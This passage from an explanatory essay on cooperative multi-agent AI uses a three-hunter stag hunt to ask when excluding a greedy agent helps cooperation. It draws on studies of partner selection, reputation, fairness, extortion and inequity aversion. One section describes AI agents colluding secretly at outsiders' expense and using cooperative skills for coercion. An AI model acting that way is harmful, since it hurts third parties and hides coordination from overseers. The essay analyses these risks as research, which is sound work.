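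A second version would give all three owners the same amount of land, but have one of them insist on 60 per cent of the price. If the other two allied in this version but not in the first, they would be responding to greed rather than strength. A third version would make the owners equal in both land and demands, but let two of them talk before the third could join. If those two allied, they would be doing so out of convenience. The researchers should also change the story and the order in which the players appear, because the models have probably read about the classic experiments and may recognise them.

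The greedy hunt would allow a finer test because Y's weight can take any value. As a rough guide, if the stag were worth 1 point and Guo and colleagues' error margins applied, GPT-4 would reliably choose G over Y only when Y's weight was above about 1.9, and Llama 3 only when it was above about 2.6. At a weight of 1.1, B gets 0.50 with G and 0.48 with Y, a difference that would be too small for either model to choose G reliably. Newer models may need a much smaller difference.

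The players should then have to act on their choice, because Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model which partner it prefers, or reading what it promises, may overstate how often the alliance would form. The test should count how often B and G reach the same stag without Y, and record their messages separately.

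## Is excluding the greedy agent good for cooperation?

Excluding a greedy agent is good for cooperation when the threat of exclusion leads it to take less. Experiments in which agents choose their partners show that this threat can work. It can't work in Huang and colleagues' hunt because the rules fix Y's share. B and G's alliance there increases their rewards and reduces Y's, but it doesn't make anyone behave better.

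### When does the threat work?

Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether letting selfish agents choose their partners would make them cooperate. Before picking a partner for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent sees what every other agent did in its last game. The agents learn by trial and error whom to pick and whether to cooperate, and each is rewarded only for its own points.

Cheating a cooperator gains an agent 1 point in this game, while an extra game of mutual cooperation is worth 3. An agent therefore does better to cooperate if doing so raises its probability of getting that extra game by more than 1/3.

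At first, nearly all the agents defected because they picked partners badly, so a good record brought no benefit. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to find cooperators, but mostly to exploit them. Exploitation fell from about episode 5,000 as more agents learned to retaliate, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and never stopped.

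Agents that retaliated against a defector were picked less often afterwards, because others could see only an agent's last action and couldn't tell retaliation from defection. At one stage, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, since they benefited from the punishment without punishing anyone themselves.

Under a simpler rule called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated, and otherwise each finds a new partner. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation*, found that learning agents can discover this rule for themselves.

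Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when Out-for-Tat helps. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get $b$ each and two defectors get $c$ each. A lone defector gets $b + c$ and leaves its partner with nothing. If $x$ is an agent's probability of cooperating, and agents play two rounds before they learn from the results, learning pushes the population towards cooperation when

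$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(x) > 2c,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of $x$ across the population. If every agent is equally cooperative, the variance is zero, and keeping a partner is no better than drawing a new one. The variance can't exceed a quarter, so $b$ must be more than eight times $c$. (The paper says four times, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Longer games make the condition easier to meet. Without any selection of partners, the population always ends up defecting.

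The same logic applies to the hunters. B can credibly threaten to leave Y only because G is a better partner. If G also took a triple share, B would gain nothing by switching.

Y also has to be able to respond. Losing most of his meat can't teach him to take less, because his weight is still 3 in the next game.

### Who decides what counts as greedy?

B and G know only that Y takes three times as much as either of them. His 6 points might be fair if he spent the morning tracking the stag before they arrived. Or he may have two children to feed, in which case the three-way hunt gives each person 2 points, and excluding Y leaves him and his children to share a hare.

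The weaker hunters also have a reason to call Y greedy when he isn't, because any two hunters eat better without a third, even if the third shares fairly.

A reputation system can make such an accusation self-fulfilling. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) study agents that know each other's reputations and decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another. Under a norm called Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping good agents and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. This would solve the problem of Anastassacos and colleagues' retaliators, since punishing a bad agent no longer hurts an agent's reputation. But if Y has a bad reputation, anyone who helps him gets one too. Under a milder norm, Simple Standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only by refusing to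 help a good one, so others can help Y without risking their own reputations.

Smit and Santos divided their agents into two groups and let the norm treat interactions within a group differently from those between groups. Some combinations of within-group and between-group rules led to fair cooperation, and others to cooperation that favoured one group. Agents that learned by trial and error reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the theory allowed. The larger group had more influence, because when it defected, the smaller group could not keep cooperating even among its own members. Similarly, two hunters who forgive each other but judge outsiders strictly could keep Y out whatever he did.

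Agents can also disagree in good faith about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players must choose the same option to get anything. The first option gives one player 4 points and the other 1, which is the higher total. The second gives them 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between the options gives the players 3 and 1.5 points on average, which maximises the product of their average rewards, another common standard of fairness. An agent following any of these standards can regard its own choice as cooperative and the other player's as selfish.

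The same standards rank the hunt's outcomes differently. If Y catches a hare, B and G's alliance has a higher total than the three-way hunt, 11 points compared with 10. The three-way hunt is better for the worst-off hunter, who gets 2 points instead of 1. The product of the three rewards is only slightly higher with the alliance, 25 compared with 24.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately and then matched them with strangers. The strangers usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, but did much worse in games with several ways when they followed different standards of fairness. In one grid game, an agent using a version of tit-for-tat mistook its partner's attempts at a fairer division for defection and punished them.

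The researchers then gave agents more than one acceptable standard. Before punishing a partner, these agents checked whether it might be following a different standard, and if so, they tried another of their own. Two agents coordinated as long as they shared at least one standard. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so an exploiter could insist on the one that gives it the highest reward. The experiments involved only two players, who knew each other's rewards. There was no third agent to judge between them or offer either one a better deal.

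### Do the same skills serve collusion?

B and G need to recognise each other as partners, predict each other's moves and prevent Y from predicting them. Two agents colluding to overcharge their customers need much the same skills. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as, broadly, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. An alliance that depends on hiding its destination from Y fits that description quite well. COLOSSEUM, the study of agents with a private channel, shows how hard it can be to tell collusion from ordinary teamwork.

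Some researchers want artificial agents to have these skills. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that cooperative AI systems would be better at working together to restrain selfish or power-seeking ones. If an outsider is trying to seize control of something important, excluding it protects everyone else. But agents with this skill could also use it to exclude outsiders that pose no such threat.

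*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) discusses at length how cooperation can cause harm. Better cooperation among criminals harms their victims, and bidders who cooperate in an auction can cheat the seller. Skills for cooperation can also make agents better at coercion. An agent that understands its partner's needs also knows which threats would hurt most, and the ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats.

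Dafoe and colleagues still expect large improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm if many agents share them. They argue that cooperation directly benefits participants, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect and may often be smaller. They also expect improvements in coercion to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder and neither gains an advantage. Finally, they argue that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

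The hunt is a hard case for the first argument. B and G gain 6 points between them by cooperating better, but 5 of those points come from Y, or all 6 if there is no hare. The harm to the outsider is therefore hardly a side effect. Better skills for everyone wouldn't change this much, because if B and G became better at dodging and Y at following them, all three would work harder for the same stag.

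The argument is stronger when there is more to gain from cooperating. With a second stag and a fourth hunter, better coordination could feed all four. So whether an alliance is good for cooperation depends partly on whether it lets agents produce more or only divide the same amount differently. Dafoe and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance which kinds of cooperation do more harm than good.

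### Can the others win a selfish agent over?

People who cheat their partners don't always need to be shut out. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI "social planner" to recommend which links to make or break between people playing a cooperation game for real money. Groups that used the planner had a cooperation rate of 77.7 per cent at the end of the game, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose links never changed.

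Earlier strategies had separated defectors from cooperators, but the planner learned to place defectors in small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods. This may work because a defector there has few people to exploit and can see cooperation succeeding. The study included 13 groups (208 people) with the planner and 11 groups (176 people) without it, so a few unusual groups are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

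The planner could recommend links for the whole network, while B and G have only each other. The people it dealt with could also change their minds. The original hunt puts Y between two generous partners, and he takes 6 of the 10 points.

Language models can also persuade one another to cooperate by giving reasons. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put five models on a team that voted on whether to cooperate with another team. Replacing one of the five with a model they had trained to argue for cooperation raised the cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the trained model could state its vote but not give reasons, the rate was only 38 per cent.

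The training taught the model to persuade but not to protect itself. Hsing and colleagues kept only examples in which the model cooperated whatever the opposing team did, and discarded those in which it reasoned about retaliation. A team that cooperates alone in this game loses 6 points while the other team gains 6, so a model that persuades its teammates to cooperate could expose them to exploitation.

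### Can two exploiters make each other cooperate?

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can use a strategy they called extortion to make cooperation profitable for its partner while keeping most of the gains for itself.

For example, take the payoffs in Anastassacos and colleagues' game. An extortionist cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. The average payoffs per round then depend on how often the partner cooperates (calculated for a partner that chooses at random):

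| Partner cooperates | Extortionist's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The partner always earns more by cooperating more, but the extortionist gains three times as much from it. If $s_E$ and $s_P$ are their average payoffs,

$$s_E - 1 = 3\,(s_P - 1).$$

This is the same ratio as between Y and each of his partners. A partner that does whatever earns it the most points will give in, but a stubborn one can defect, losing 0.8 points per round while the extortionist loses 2.4.

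Two players who both follow this fixed rule would soon be stuck in mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after the other defects. Weis and colleagues found that agents that can learn to extort each other may end up cooperating instead.

The agents played 100-round games, half against another learner and half against a simple opponent whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The learners had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. Under these conditions, two quite different learning algorithms ended up cooperating, on average over ten runs.

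To study the process step by step, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against only the simple opponents. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and respond in the way that earned it the most reward. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an opponent that adapts to maximize its own reward is easy to push into cooperating on bad terms. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each made the other more cooperative, first within single games and then more permanently as training continued.

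The learners cooperated only when they were uncertain about their opponents. When the researchers told them whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner, the learners went back to mutual defection. If an agent never has to adapt during a game, its partner has no adaptation to exploit and no way to push it towards cooperation.

This offers a way to deal with a greedy partner when no other partner is available. It works only if the partner can change, which Y can't. The experiment also had only two players with identical payoffs, for whom mutual cooperation was the obvious fair outcome. With a third player, two agents that had learned to pressure each other into cooperating might find it easier to join forces against that player.

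### Would agents that dislike inequality do better?

Designers can also give agents a preference for equal outcomes. Edward Hughes and others did this in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), which adapts a model from economics. An agent's satisfaction falls when others earn more than it does and also when it earns more than they do. In a simple version for $n$ agents with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, agent $i$ maximises

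$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ works like envy and $\beta$ like guilt. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, guilt helped cooperation because it lowered agents' reward for eating apples while others cleaned. In a game where greedy picking stops apples from growing back, envy helped because envious agents punished those who picked too many.

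Selfish players can exploit an agent's guilt. In the snowdrift game, clearing all six drifts gives each of the four agents 36 points, but the agents who clear them lose 24 points in total. If all four share the work equally, each ends up with 30. If one is selfish and the other three feel too guilty to leave the work undone, those three end up with 28 each and the selfish one gets 36, which is 6 more than it would get by sharing the work.

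Envy can protect against this, but it can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose one agent faces three others who never clear anything. If it clears a drift, it earns 2 points and each of the others earns 6, so its satisfaction is $2 - 4\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, it prefers not to clear the drift, and everyone gets nothing.

B and G would still exclude Y even if they disliked inequality. By the same formula, B's satisfaction is $5 - 2\beta$ in the alliance and $2 - 2\alpha$ in the three-way hunt. He prefers the alliance unless $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$ by more than 1.5, which would mean he cared more about Y having less than about his own payoff. Envy, which raises $\alpha$, makes exclusion more attractive because it lowers his satisfaction with the three-way hunt.

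If Y disliked inequality, he might take less even when he could take more. Making the exploiter feel guilty would help far more than making his victims feel guilty, but a designer who controls only the victims can't change how the exploiter feels.

### When do unequal resources help?

Some inequality can support cooperation. *Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (Hauser et al., 2019) studied groups whose members differed in how much they could contribute and how productive their contributions were. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation, but giving the more productive members somewhat more to contribute could make cooperation easier to sustain.

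An example with invented numbers shows why. Two players have 20 points between them each round and can keep their points or put them in a shared pool. The skilled player's points grow by 90 per cent in the pool, and the other player's by 10 per cent. The two then split the pool equally. If either player holds anything back, the other never contributes again.

| Skilled player's points | Other player's points | Each player's reward if both contribute everything | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
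|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.0 | 47% |
| 12 | 8 | 15.8 | 32% |
| 8 | 12 | 14.2 | 71% |

The less skilled player is more tempted to hold back. Giving him fewer points makes him more dependent on the skilled player, so he has more to lose if cooperation ends. But if the skilled player had 19 points and the other had 1, full cooperation would earn each of them 18.6. The skilled player could keep 19 by contributing nothing, so cooperation would fail however long the game lasted.

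Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with people. Groups earned the most when the more productive members had more to contribute, but cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive members had more.

These results are about what people contribute to a group, while Y's weight determines what he takes from it. They still suggest checking what an agent contributes before calling it greedy. Y contributes no more than B or G, so nothing in the hunt justifies his triple share.

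A designer may be able to change how gains are divided without excluding anyone. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023) describes an AI system that learned to redistribute money among people who started with unequal amounts. The aim was a scheme that those people would prefer. The learned scheme partly offset the unequal starting wealth and penalised people who contributed little relative to what they had. A poor player who contributed most of his money would therefore fare better than a rich player who contributed the same sum.

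### What should a designer measure?

An experiment that counts only how often B and G escape would treat every successful exclusion as good news. The rewards give a more complicated picture:

| Outcome | B | G | Y | Total | Worst-off hunter | Y's loss compared with the greedy three-way hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hunt, Y takes a triple share | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | – |
| B and G hunt, Y catches a hare | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
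| B and G hunt, Y finds no hare | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| All three hunt and share equally | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Judging the alliance requires both the total reward, which shows whether it produced anything extra, and the worst-off hunter's reward, which shows whether it just left a different hunter poor. The total barely changes across these outcomes, while the lowest reward ranges from 0 to 3.33.

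A single measure of equality can give the same score whether a greedy agent exploits his partners or they exclude him. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues measure inequality by the squared distance of rewards from their average. The hunters' final rewards score 3.56 both when Y takes a triple share, making one hunter rich and two poor, and when B and G leave him with a hare, making two rich and one poor.

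The designer should record the outsider's loss separately, along with whether the outsider chose to stay out. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, agents could decide whether to join a group that shared what it had learned, and those that stayed out earned less. An agent that B and G shut out also earns less, but it did not choose to stay out.

The most useful test is whether an excluded agent can return by accepting less. Suppose the three hunters together could bring in a stag worth $V'$, and Y could choose how much of it to take. B and G would take him back only if they still got 5 points each, so Y could take at most $V' - 10$. If the stag is worth 14 with his help, he can return for up to 4 points, and all three can do better than when he hunts hares. If it is worth only 10, B and G won't take him back for any share above zero, even an equal one.

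Y could still win one of them over by taking less than half of a stag, but then the other hunter would be left out. Exclusion can discipline a greedy agent without making the group more cooperative, because hunting a stag takes only two. A designer who wants all three to eat well would have to add a second stag and a fourth hunter, or make a third hunter's help useful.
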